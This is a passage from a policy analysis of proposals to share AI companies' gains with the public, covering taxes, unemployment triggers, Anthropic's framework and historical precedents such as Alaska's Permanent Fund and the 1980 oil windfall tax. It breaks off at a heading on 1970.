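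Korinek and Lockwood therefore support token taxes on consumers and would exempt businesses, as a value-added tax does. The exemption would be efficient but would shrink the tax base. If households paid $30 billion of the $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic take in, a 3 percent tax would raise $900 million, or less than $3 for each American.

They are much less supportive of compute taxes, at least for now, because chips and data centers are capital and taxing them discourages investment. The economist Brian Albrecht is blunter in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, where he compares it to taxing ladders to protect people who climb coconut trees with their bare hands. He would let ladders get cheap and tax the coconuts instead.

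Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz found that when redistribution is costly, a tax on technology that replaces workers can steer companies toward technology that makes workers more productive. This works only while labor still has substantial value, so the argument for a compute or token tax is strongest early on, when the tax would raise the least.

The other argument is that the tax code already favors machines. Wamhoff and colleagues compare a business that spends $500,000 on a machine with one that pays an employee $500,000 over ten years. The first can deduct the whole amount at once, while the second deducts it year by year. At the 21 percent corporate rate, each business eventually saves $105,000, but at 5 percent interest the immediate deduction is worth about $20,000 more, or 4 percent of the machine's price. Payroll taxes put hiring at a larger disadvantage. Dynan and colleagues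 say that abolishing them would cut the cost of employing people by roughly 15 percent. A 3 percent tax on AI would offset only part of this bias, and it would also apply to AI that replaces no workers. Slower deductions for machines or lower payroll taxes would reduce the bias more directly.

Korinek and Lockwood do see a role for compute taxes in a much stranger economy, in which AI systems act on their own and reinvest most of what they produce in their own growth. Taxes on human consumption would then miss most of the economy, and the government would have to decide how much AI capital to tax away each year and how much to leave to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4 percent a year. If $10 trillion of AI capital grew by 20 percent to $12 trillion, a 4 percent tax would raise $480 billion, or about $1,400 for each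 American, and the remaining capital would still be 15 percent larger than the year before.

Korinek is on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Anthropic wrote in *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) that taxes on tokens and compute deserved serious study even though they would reduce its revenue and profits.

Other economists would rather tax capital of every kind. Dynan and colleagues think that taxing only AI companies would require solving the "daunting" problem of defining an AI company. Gordon and Patel cite the same paper's debt projections. Federal debt is now 101 percent of national output, and it would rise to about 126 percent by 2056 even under the most favorable of the paper's four AI scenarios. If the government taxed the AI gains that go to owners of capital at ordinary income rates, debt would fall below its present level. Dynan and colleagues warn that higher taxes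 on capital would reduce investment and that some of it would move abroad.

OpenAI took this side in the April 2026 recommendations that also proposed its wealth fund. It suggested shifting taxes from labor toward capital as AI moves income the same way, but it did not say how high the new taxes should be. Raising the capital gains rate would not be enough by itself, because under current law a founder whose shares rise by $10 billion owes nothing until he sells them. If he keeps them until he dies, nobody pays income tax on that gain.

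### Taxes that rise with unemployment

Congress can pass a law now that takes effect, or expands, only if a specified condition is met later, which economists call a trigger. With a trigger, people who expect AI to cause mass unemployment and people who doubt it can agree on a tax that stays low unless the forecast proves right. Congress also avoids having to pass a law in the middle of a crisis.

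Casar's 2 and 3 percent rates apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less, and increase when unemployment is higher. All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, modeled on the New Deal agency that hired millions of people in the 1930s. The new agency would make grants to states, cities, schools and nonprofits to hire people for child care, housing, infrastructure and other work. The jobs would have to provide at least 30 hours a week, health coverage and 12 weeks of paid leave.

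One percentage point of unemployment is about 1.7 million people. If each such job cost $60,000 in pay and benefits, hiring all of them would cost $102 billion a year. A 3 percent tax on $100 billion of revenue would pay for 50,000 jobs. Even a 9 percent tax on $500 billion of revenue would pay for 750,000.

The trigger in Casar's bill is U-4, which adds to the headline unemployment rate people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none for them. If six of 100 people working or looking for work are unemployed, and two of the six give up for that reason, the headline rate falls from 6 percent to 4.1 percent (four out of 98), although nobody has found a job. U-4 stays at 6 percent. It does not capture people who retire early, go back to school or take a worse job, which is how much of the damage from AI might appear.

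Neither measure separates the effects of AI from those of an ordinary recession. Unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009 because of a financial crisis. Under a law like Casar's, that would have raised taxes on AI companies just as their customers were cutting back. One could argue that people need jobs whatever the cause of unemployment, but raising taxes then would weaken the claim that AI companies are paying for harm they have done.

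Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, has worked on a different trigger. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) reported in March that one of Schatz's planned bills would start an automatic federal response if unemployment stayed above 5.5 percent for two quarters. Waiting six months protects against a false alarm, but people who lost their jobs in the first month would wait at least that long for the response.

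Casar's bill has made little progress. The House sent it to the Education and Workforce Committee and to Ways and Means, where Nixon's plan began. Like the Sanders bill, it will expire in early January.

### Anthropic's three levels

In June 2026, Anthropic announced its fund for policy trials and a set of policies organized around unemployment. Its *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) describes three levels of disruption and what the government should do at each.

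| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Investment accounts extended toward all working-age adults, which could hold shares in AI companies; insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs; training grants; tax credits for companies that keep and retrain staff |
| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment insurance; monthly payments to people who have used it up; help for the hardest-hit industries; rules and incentives to slow the pace of layoffs |
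| Above historical peaks | Longer and broader income support; possible new taxes and a possible basic income or public wealth fund |

The first level is in effect a list of things to do now, since unemployment was 4.3 percent when Anthropic published it and 4.0 percent in November. Anthropic acknowledges that the investment accounts would not cushion layoffs that come soon, because the money needs time to grow. At a 7 percent return, $1,000 would become about $1,145 after two years and $1,970 after ten.

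At the second level, Anthropic relies mostly on an existing program, Extended Benefits. Congress created it in 1970, the year the Finance Committee rejected Nixon's plan, to lengthen unemployment insurance automatically when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic says the trigger can take effect late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions on top of it. The company wants a trigger that works automatically and in the same way in every state. It also suggests monthly payments for people who never qualified for unemployment insurance, provided they can document a job search, with more money for those who take work in understaffed fields.

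At the third level, the link between working and having an income may break. For this level, Anthropic lists possible sources of money, including higher capital gains taxes, broad consumption taxes, and levies on AI measured by tokens, compute or revenue. It also lists possible ways to distribute the money, including a universal basic income. But it says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" and gives no tax rates or payment amounts.

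Amodei goes slightly further in the essay he published alongside Anthropic's proposals. He suggests paying for a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, but does not say which companies are relevant or how high the taxes would be. Without those details, it is hard to estimate the proposal's cost or to vote against it. Nixon, by contrast, gave Congress figures to debate.

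The trigger for the third level is also vague. Unemployment peaked at 14.8 percent in April 2020, the highest in monthly figures that go back to 1948, but economists estimate that it was about 25 percent in 1933. The difference is about 17 million people in today's workforce. In the extreme scenario of the economic model behind Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the economy is growing by more than 15 percent a year by 2030 and unemployment reaches 11.9 percent. That would be a disaster for millions of families and produce enormous gains to share, yet it would not clearly reach the third level. The model leaves out recessions and financial panics, which could push unemployment higher, and Anthropic says governments should also watch wages and labor's share of income. Still, if unemployment is the main trigger, the basic income and the taxes to pay for it might never start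 in Anthropic's own most extreme scenario.

On the evidence so far, none of this is urgent. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labor market. But a new tax takes time to write, pass and collect, so a government that waits for the third level before choosing one would have to borrow in the meantime.

### The oil windfall that never came

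The United States has already tried to pay for public spending out of one industry's expected windfall. In 1979 President Carter decided to remove price controls on American crude oil as the Iranian revolution was driving up world prices. Producers stood to make huge gains on oil they had already found. Carter asked Congress to tax those gains, and he signed the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax Act on April 2, 1980, while his reduced welfare bill was failing in the Senate.

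Despite its name, the tax did not fall on profits. It was an excise on each barrel, charged on the difference between the selling price and a base price that Congress set and adjusted for inflation. For oil from older fields, the base started at $12.81 and major companies paid 70 percent of the difference. Ignoring inflation and some smaller adjustments:

| Selling price | Amount above the base | Tax per barrel |
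|---|---|---|
| $30.00 | $17.19 | $12.03 |
| $20.00 | $7.19 | $5.03 |
| $12.81 | $0 | $0 |

This avoided arguments over how to measure profit, but it made the revenue very sensitive to the price. When the price fell by a third, from $30 to $20, the tax fell by 58 percent.

Forecasters had assumed that oil would keep getting more expensive, but the average price of American crude fell from about $32 a barrel in 1981 to $12.51 in 1986, below even the original base price for old oil. The Congressional Research Service later reported that the government had expected to collect $393 billion by 1990 and collected about $80 billion. The Treasury gained only about half of that, because companies could deduct the tax from their taxable income.

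The act assigned 60 percent of the net revenue to income tax cuts, 25 percent to aid for low-income households and 15 percent to energy and transportation. The tax would begin to phase out once it had raised $227 billion, or in January 1991 at the latest. The low-income share of $227 billion would have been $57 billion, compared with $10 billion from the roughly $40 billion that the Treasury actually gained. By 1988 the tax was raising almost nothing, while companies and the Internal Revenue Service still had to do the paperwork. The oil industry had argued all along that the tax discouraged domestic production. Congress repealed it that August as part of a trade bill.

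The act's division of the money was a guide and not a binding rule, so the spending did not simply end with the tax. In 1981, Congress cut income taxes by far more than the oil tax could have paid for. The act also created a program to help poor households with their heating bills. Congress funded it through ordinary yearly appropriations, where it competed with all other federal spending, and it has outlived the tax by decades.

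Under Casar's bill, by contrast, the new jobs would depend on a trust fund that AI companies pay into. If competition drove down the price of AI while businesses kept replacing workers with it, the fund could shrink as the need for it grew, unless the higher tax rate made up the difference. But Casar's tax would bring in steadier revenue than the oil tax did, because it applies to all of a company's AI revenue and not only the part above a base. If sales fell by a third and the rate stayed the same, the tax would raise a third less. A tax on excess profits would behave more like the oil tax, and could raise nothing in a bad year. It might still be a good tax, because it interferes least with investment, but Congress should not promise a fixed monthly payment out of it.

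## What has made a promise to share future gains last?

The 1980 oil tax produced little for poor households because the price of oil fell. A promise to share future gains can also fail when the gains do arrive, because whoever made it may by then be rich enough to break it, a difficulty known as the commitment problem.

### How a cheap promise becomes an expensive one

Suppose an AI company wants permission to build data centers. They would be worth $10 billion to the company and would cost the public $3 billion, for example through higher electricity bills. In return, the company promises the public a tenth of any windfall. It has a 5 percent chance of making $1 trillion, so on average the promise costs it:

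5 percent × 10 percent × $1 trillion = $5 billion

Both sides come out ahead, so both should want the deal.

If the company does make $1 trillion, it will owe the public $100 billion, but by then the data centers will be running and the public cannot take back its permission. If refusing to pay would cost the company $30 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, it will refuse, or offer at most $30 billion to settle. The public can therefore expect no more than $1.5 billion on average, half of what the data centers cost it, so a public that thinks ahead will turn the company down.

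| Expected gain | Company | Public |
|---|---|---|
| The company has to keep its promise | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| It can break the promise, and the public trusts it anyway | $8.5 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| It can break the promise, and the public refuses permission | $0 | $0 |

A company that nobody trusts would gain $5 billion by making its promise unbreakable. It could do that by giving the public a tenth of its shares on the day it gets permission. On the same odds, the shares would also cost it $5 billion, and the company would have no later payment to refuse.

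*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that plans can fail this way even when everyone agrees on the goal and nobody is greedy or shortsighted. In one example, the government would prefer that nobody lived on a flood plain. It can announce that it will never build levees there, but people will build houses anyway because they expect the government to protect the houses once they are standing. They are right, since by then building levees is the best choice.

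Kydland and Prescott call a plan consistent if each step is still the best choice when the time comes to take it, given what people have already done. The best plan is often inconsistent. Part of the reason for choosing a future policy is its effect on what people do now, and that reason no longer applies once they have acted.

Their other example, patents, is closer to AI. Once someone has invented a product, the public would be better off if everyone could copy it. But if governments acted on that, few people would spend money on inventing, so the law fixes the length of a patent in advance. AI investors face a similar risk. Congress could promise to take no more than 3 percent of AI revenue, then find, once the data centers were built, that it could take 30 percent without losing the data centers. If companies are offering shares as insurance against regulation, as Zuckerman suspects,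 that insurance is worth little unless the deal also binds the government.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson apply the same reasoning to political power. In a country run by a rich elite, ordinary people may occasionally become strong enough to threaten a revolution. The elite can calm them by handing out money and promising more next year. But *Our Argument* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2006) points out that the threat may be gone by then, and the elite will have no reason to pay. Their earlier paper, *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, states that "current transfers do not ensure future transfers." People who know that their power is temporary should therefore demand something that will outlast it, as people in nineteenth-century Europe did when they demanded the vote.

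On this logic, the public should ask AI companies for shares or legal rights now, while the companies still need permits, staff and goodwill, and should put little weight on pledges. If AI replaced a lot of labor, workers would also lose much of the leverage they get from striking. The comparison has limits, because Americans already have the vote and would keep it after a windfall, so they could tax a company that broke its word. But a very rich company could lobby to block the tax, and Acemoglu and Robinson accept that money gives some citizens more political influence even in successful democracies.

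### Payments that create their own defenders

Political scientists have a more hopeful theory, which they call policy feedback. Once a government starts paying people, they plan around the money, organize to protect it and vote against politicians who threaten it. Paul Pierson's *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) found that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut social programs much less than they had hoped. Cutting a benefit hurts a known group of people immediately, while the savings are spread so thinly that few taxpayers notice.

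Eric Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that whether a reform lasts depends on whether people rearrange their lives or businesses around it. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, they reorganized their routes and fleets around the new rules, which made it hard to go back. In 1986 Congress closed many tax loopholes in exchange for lower rates, but few people had a stake in keeping them closed, and later Congresses opened new ones. Acemoglu and Robinson explain the survival of democracies in much the same way, arguing that parties and unions that have invested in elections will fight to keep them.

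The two theories differ over who gains power with time. If commitment problems dominate, the payer gains power when the money arrives, and only a binding commitment made beforehand will last. Recipients gain power as soon as payments start if feedback dominates, so the best protection is to start paying early and pay many people. A promise to share a future AI windfall has no recipients yet, so feedback cannot protect it until the first payment.

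### Alaska's savings and Alaska's dividend

Alaska had already wasted one oil windfall when it set up its Permanent Fund. After the discovery of oil at Prudhoe Bay in 1968, the state sold drilling leases for $900 million, about seven times its annual budget. *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (Goldsmith, 2011) reports that the state had spent all of that money before any oil flowed. In 1976, a year before production began, voters amended the state constitution by two to one. The amendment required at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties to go into the fund, and it allowed legislators to invest the principal but not spend it.

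The amendment was much looser about the fund's earnings, which would go into the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law." In 1980 the legislature used that exception to create a dividend that paid adults $50 for each year they had lived in the state since 1959. The U.S. Supreme Court struck this down because it treated newcomers unequally, and in June 1982 Alaska sent out equal payments of $1,000 instead.

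Later dividends followed a formula. The state took 21 percent of the fund's net income over five years and divided half of that among eligible residents. If the fund earned $20 billion in five years, the dividends would total $2.1 billion, or $3,500 for each of 600,000 people.

Supporters hoped that a yearly check would give Alaskans a personal reason to guard the fund (Bohrer 2025, *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund*). For a long time the check did. In 1999, with oil revenue falling, the governor and most legislators backed a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. The plan guaranteed a dividend of at least $1,700 for two years and about $1,340 after that, but 83 percent of voters rejected it in an advisory vote (Ballotpedia, *Alaska Permanent Fund to Balance State Budget Advisory Question (1999)*). The next year, the dividend formula paid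 $1,964. Goldsmith adds that the public was suspicious even of a proposal, supported by the fund's own managers, to run the fund more like a university endowment.

Then oil prices collapsed again. In 2016 the legislature approved $1.362 billion for dividends, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it. A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that under the 1976 amendment the dividend formula operated automatically and the governor couldn't veto the payments. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The state constitution bans setting aside revenue for a particular purpose, and the amendment exempted money going into the fund but not income coming out. Legislators therefore had to approve each year's dividend, and the governor could cut it.

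The legislature had voted on the money every year since 1982. The formula lasted 34 years on political support alone and has not returned.

| Year | Paid to each person | What the formula would have paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 | About $2,000 |
| 2017 | $1,100 | More than $2,300 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | About $3,800 |
| 2026 | $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs | About $3,650 |

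Alaska's 2025 dividend was the smallest in the state's history after inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). This happened even though Alaskans had elected Mike Dunleavy governor in 2018 after he campaigned for full dividends. He put a full dividend in each of his eight budgets, and the legislature rejected all eight, Sabbatini (2026) reports in *First the House budget had no PFD*. In the spring of 2026 a House committee approved a full dividend by 6 votes to 5, but most of the money would have come from a reserve that can be opened only by a three-fourths vote of both chambers. The committee's leaders said that would never happen.

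The dividend now competes with public services for the fund's earnings. Legislators began using those earnings to pay for services in 2018, and the journalist James Brooks reports that the fund now covers 50 to 60 percent of state operations in an ordinary year. A full dividend in 2026 would have cost about $2.4 billion, roughly three-fifths of the $3.8 billion that the fund sent to the state in its latest fiscal year. Alaska has no state income tax to replace that money. People who benefit from the fund still defend it, but they now include parents who want to protect school funding as well as residents who want to protect their dividend.

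Alaska's dividend still has some political protection. Payments were larger in the election years 2022, 2024 and 2026 than in 2023 and 2025, and the state has never skipped one. In 2024, it paid about 624,000 people, or 84 percent of the population, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*.

Alaska's voters protected the Permanent Fund's principal in the state constitution, and no legislature has spent it in the fifty years since. *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (Alaska News, 2026) reported that the fund stood at $91.9 billion this autumn. The principal has done much better than the dividend, which has no constitutional protection, although both depended on the same voters and oil and went through the same budget crises.

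### The two programs that passed in the 1970s

Supplemental Security Income (SSI), the federal payment to poor people who are aged, blind or disabled, has no constitutional protection and a much weaker constituency. It had about 4 million recipients at the end of 1974, its first year, and 7.39 million in December 2025, according to the Social Security Administration's *SSI Monthly Statistics, July 2026* (2026). That is about 2 percent of Americans, and many of them are too old or ill to campaign. Yet the basic federal payment for one person has roughly kept pace with prices, rising from $140 a month in 1974 to $994.

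Congress soon made the SSI payment rise automatically with prices, but not the rest of the formula. The $20 of monthly income and $65 of earnings that SSI does not count have not changed since 1974. If the $20 had kept up with prices, it would be more than $130. A person with more than $2,000 in savings cannot qualify, and Congress last raised that limit in 1989. SSI became stingier without a vote because legislators left these dollar amounts alone while prices rose. Critics of Nixon's plan had feared the same would happen to its $1,600 guarantee.

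Supplemental Security Income, like Alaska's dividend, needs an appropriation every year. But federal law entitles each eligible person to the payment. Congress provides "such sums as may be necessary" and approves some of the next year's money in advance. In its *FY 2026 Congressional Justification*, the Social Security Administration requested $23.5 billion for the first quarter of fiscal 2027 so that payments would continue if the next budget were late. Congress starts from the amount it owes and can borrow to pay it, whereas Alaska's legislators decide how much the state can afford.

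Congress did cut SSI in 1996, when it was trying to balance the budget and rewriting welfare. It removed people whose only disability was addiction, barred most noncitizens, and narrowed the rules for disabled children, roughly 100,000 of whom lost their benefits. The next year it let noncitizens already receiving SSI stay on it. Both decisions fit the old distinction between deserving and undeserving poor people, and Congress did not change the payment itself.

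That year Congress also abolished Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the program Nixon had wanted to replace. It too had entitled every eligible family to a payment. Congress replaced it with a fixed annual grant to the states of about $16.5 billion, which has since lost about half its value to inflation. So a federal entitlement did not protect poor mothers who were expected to work, though a very similar one protected people who were not expected to work.

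The Earned Income Tax Credit grew much faster than SSI. In 1975 it paid about 6 million families a total of $1.25 billion. In 2024 it paid about 23 million households a total of about $64 billion. The maximum credit for a family with two children has risen from $400 in the first year, or about $2,400 in today's money, to $7,316 now.

Congress raised the maximum Earned Income Tax Credit to $500 for 1979 and left it there until 1985, by which time inflation had cut its value by about 30 percent. The 1986 tax reform restored the lost value and tied the credit to inflation, and Congress enlarged it again in 1990, 1993 and 2009, under presidents of both parties. Because the credit is part of the tax code, it needs no yearly appropriation.

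The Earned Income Tax Credit survived a serious attack in 1995, when the new Republican majorities in Congress voted to cut it by roughly $30 billion over seven years and President Clinton vetoed the bill. Four years later, House Republicans proposed to save money by paying it in monthly installments. They dropped the idea after George W. Bush, then running for president, objected that they should not "balance their budget on the backs of the poor." Recipients were scattered and poorly organized, and had little to do with either result. But the credit had allies in both parties because it paid only people who worked.

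### The child payments of 2021

The enlarged Child Tax Credit of 2021 did not last, which suggests that the political support a program builds does not depend mainly on how many people get a check. In March 2021, as part of its pandemic relief, Congress raised the credit from $2,000 a child to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older ones. For the first time, families with no earnings could get the full credit. From July to December, the Treasury sent half of the money in monthly payments. By the end of the year, the payments were reaching about 36 million families with more than 61 million children, over four-fifths of the children in the country.

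| Family with a four-year-old and an eight-year-old | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent earns nothing | $0 | $6,600 | $0 |
| Parent earns $60,000 | $4,000 | $6,600 | $4,000 |

This was the closest the United States has come to a guaranteed income for families since Carter's first plan. Child poverty, on the Census Bureau's broader measure, fell to 5.2 percent in 2021 and rose to 12.4 percent in 2022, although the end of other pandemic aid explains part of the rise.

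Congress had enacted the 2021 increase in the child tax credit for one year. It cost more than $100 billion, and a permanent version would have added over $1 trillion to the official ten-year cost of any bill that contained it. Democrats expected that once parents had the money, nobody would dare to take it away. In November 2021 the House voted 220 to 213 for a bill that would have continued the increase for another year. The Senate was split 50–50, no Republican supported the bill, and Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, refused to vote for it. He objected to its cost and wanted to limit the credit to parents who worked. The last monthly payment went out on December 15, four days before he announced that he would vote no.

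Six months may have been too short for parents to organize or to build the money into their plans. Many had also received stimulus checks and may have seen these payments as more of the same. Feedback theorists can fairly say that the payments ended before feedback had time to work. If so, feedback takes years, and a benefit has to survive those years by some other means.

The $2,000 amount of the older, smaller credit was also due to expire, after 2025. In July 2025 a Republican Congress made it permanent, raised it to $2,200 and indexed it to inflation. Families with no earnings still get nothing. Both versions reached most parents through the tax system, but Congress renewed the cheaper one, which was tied to work.

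### Which features went with survival?

| | Legal protection | Share who receive it | Tied to work? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's savings | State constitution | None directly | No | Untouched since 1976 |
| Alaska's dividend | Ordinary law and a yearly vote | 84 percent of residents | No | Paid every year, but below the formula since 2016 |
| SSI | Entitlement in federal law, tied to prices | 2 percent of Americans | No, but recipients are not expected to work | Basic payment kept its value |
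| Earned Income Tax Credit | Permanent since 1978, tied to prices since the 1986 reform | About 23 million households | Yes | Tripled in value |
| Enlarged Child Tax Credit | One-year law | Over four-fifths of children | No | Lapsed |

Paying nearly everyone did not protect a payment in these cases. Legislators cut or dropped only the two payments that went to nearly everyone, probably because they cost a lot. Sanders's proposed $1,000 for every American would cost about $350 billion a year, so it would stand out in any budget crisis.

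Payment through the tax system does not explain which programs lasted either, since one of the tax credits tripled in value and the other lapsed, but it does help a program avoid the yearly fight over appropriations. The federal cases fit the explanation that programs last when they tie the money to work or limit it to people who cannot work. Alaska fits less well, because nobody has to work for the dividend and most Alaskans regard it as their share of property that the public owns. Supporters of a public stake in AI hope for the same attitude, and they have a better chance of getting it if the public owns the shares than if Congress taxes some people to pay others.

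Neither theory fully explains why having money in hand mattered. Alaska's fund had its own income, so the state could pay some dividend every year, even when oil revenue collapsed. But a large fund also attracts competing demands, and once the legislature began spending the earnings on schools, a smaller share went to the dividend.

The clearest difference between promises that lasted and those that did not was whether payments continued when legislators did nothing. SSI and the Earned Income Tax Credit rise with prices without any action by Congress. The enlarged child credit ended because Congress did not pass a new law in 2021, and Alaska pays no dividend unless its legislature passes an appropriation. In American legislatures, a committee chairman or a single senator can often stop a bill, as Long did in 1970 and Manchin did in 2021, which favors whichever outcome is automatic. Payments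 under Sanders's bill would be vulnerable because they too would need a vote.

Alaska's constitutional protection would be hard to copy nationally because a federal amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states. Giving people shares in AI companies, held in their own accounts, might offer the most similar protection, since the government has to compensate people when it takes their property. Congress could still tax the accounts, and people who were allowed to sell their shares might have none left when the windfall came.

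Four programs cannot prove much about any one feature. Five features that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and four cases cover at most four of them. The programs also differed in cost, the state of the budget and the party in power. Choosing other cases could change the conclusions too. In 1972, for example, Congress passed the other half of Nixon's 1969 package, which shared federal revenue with state and local governments. Its recipients included nearly every city and county in the country, and few groups are better at lobbying. Congress still dropped the states in 1980 and ended the program in 1986 to save money.

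Governments made all of these promises and funded them from taxes or from oil under public land. Alaska's amendment restricted the state's own legislature, while the oil companies owed their royalties under leases they had already signed. None of these cases shows whether a private company would hand over its own profits after becoming enormously rich, and OpenAI dropped its profit cap too early to test this.

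## Would a coalition for sharing AI gains hold where that of 1970 broke?

A payment cannot build up defenders until Congress enacts it, and none of the plans to share AI profits is close to passing. Their supporters will try again in January 2027, when a Republican president will face a Democratic House and Senate, as Nixon did. Democrats held 57 Senate seats and 243 House seats when Nixon took office. The morning after the November 2026 elections, Hashim wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats.

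### Who wants what

Sanders wants power over the companies as well as money from them. According to Roll Call, he said that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful AI developments, and that Altman's ideas do not go that far. The two men had met in early June, just after Sanders announced his plan. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) of the Associated Press reported that Altman supported public equity in AI companies but not a 50 percent stake.

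Trump speaks of a "partnership" and promised in June that "the public will become very rich." Zuckerman notes that in Trump's second term the government has already taken holdings in Intel, U.S. Steel and several mining companies. Trump is also under pressure from his own supporters. Lichtenberg reports that Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, has used his podcast to attack AI companies over copyright and lost jobs, while the White House turned away Republican lawmakers who wanted to regulate them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* that Bannon thinks the government should force the companies to hand over half their shares. He is closer on this to Sanders than to Trump, who has asked only for donations. Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, counts the two among the unlikely allies that the backlash against AI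 has produced.

The companies favor sharing in forms they help to design. People in the industry told Nolan that a donated stake might be 1 to 5 percent. She points out that giving away a small stake before it goes public costs OpenAI relatively little and earns goodwill. Trump's announcement surprised Anthropic, which was not discussing equity with the administration.

Critics on the right object to state ownership of any size. Kimball (2026) warned in the Washington Examiner article *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that a government with half the shares would have a reason to make sure the companies never fail. Sanders's bill forbids the fund to bail out AI companies, but that only partly answers Kimball, because a later Congress could rescue them with other money.

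Some critics on the left object that a public stake would protect the companies. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that public ownership would tie the public interest to corporate profits and reward the government for deregulating. In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) similarly objects that OpenAI's fund would link social programs to the industry's success. He distrusts the company partly because it lobbied against a 2024 California safety bill that contained several ideas it now recommends. The National Memo's *Why We Don't Need (Or Want) Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fun* (2026), written by a self-described "big fan" of Sanders, also opposes his fund. But Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics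 overlook the "civic dividends" of government stakes.

Unions have put their effort into policies other than a dividend. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, published a list of AI priorities that included collective bargaining, training and limits on how employers use the technology, but not a dividend. According to The New Republic, a poll commissioned by Working Families Power, a group tied to the union-backed Working Families Party, found working-class support for a large retraining program paid for partly by a tax on corporations that replace workers with AI. Casar's bill, which would tax AI to create jobs, fits this agenda better than the Sanders fund does.

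| | Wants | Would probably refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and his allies | Half the shares, with votes, and yearly payments | A small stake without votes |
| Trump | Shares donated by the companies | Unclear |
| OpenAI | A public fund that AI companies help design | A 50 percent transfer |
| Anthropic | Its own fund now, with taxes and income support if unemployment soars | Unclear |
| Free-market conservatives | No government ownership | A public stake of any size |
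| Critics on the left | Regulation and ordinary taxes | A public budget that depends on AI profits |
| Unions | Bargaining rights, training and jobs | Cash in place of jobs |

### What the 2026 election changed

Groups formed to influence AI policy spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections, Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions*. The side that wants light regulation spent $27.9 million, mostly through the Leading the Future network. The network's donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife. Groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million. Anthropic had given $20 million to one of them, Public First Action, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*.

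Two groups on the stricter side campaigned against eleven candidates, and all eleven lost. Voters also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, 40 of them against the industry. But many of the eleven candidates might have lost anyway in a landslide year, so their defeats are a poor test of campaign money. The industry may also have plenty left to spend. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans together gave $75 million, more than twice what their side had spent on the races by November 6.

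The two sides fought mainly over regulation and whether federal law should override state AI laws, so none of this was a vote on sharing AI profits. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races. Both can be right, since a voter can call several issues major and still choose a candidate because of one of them.

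Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, thinks the result gave her party a mandate for "guardrails." In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) says Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. If her colleagues agree, a dividend will have to compete for time with bills on safety, jobs and data centers, just as the family payment competed for time on the Senate's crowded schedule in December 1970.

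Democrats may also disagree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to fracture because many types of Democrat won, with little consensus about AI. Geography could make this worse, because Democrats hold all four Senate seats in the two states where the largest AI companies have their headquarters: California (Nvidia, Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic) and Washington (Amazon and Microsoft). Some will support a large public stake anyway, but Nixon's plan also met its strongest resistance inside the majority party, from Southern Democrats whose local employers stood to lose.

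Republican votes will matter whatever Democrats do. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. With 261 House votes and 56 Senate votes, Democrats would need 29 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Nixon's plan drew 102 Republican votes in the House, but it was a Republican president's bill. An AI plan backed by Trump might draw a similar number, but one backed only by Sanders would not.

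Supporters have one tool that Nixon's allies lacked. Budget reconciliation, created in 1974, lets a simple majority of the Senate pass taxes and spending despite a filibuster. But senators can strike out provisions whose effect on the budget is incidental to some other purpose, and rules on how a public commission votes its shares would be obvious candidates for removal. The easiest way to pass Sanders's bill might therefore secure the money but not public control over the companies.

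### Are they repeating the moves of 1970?

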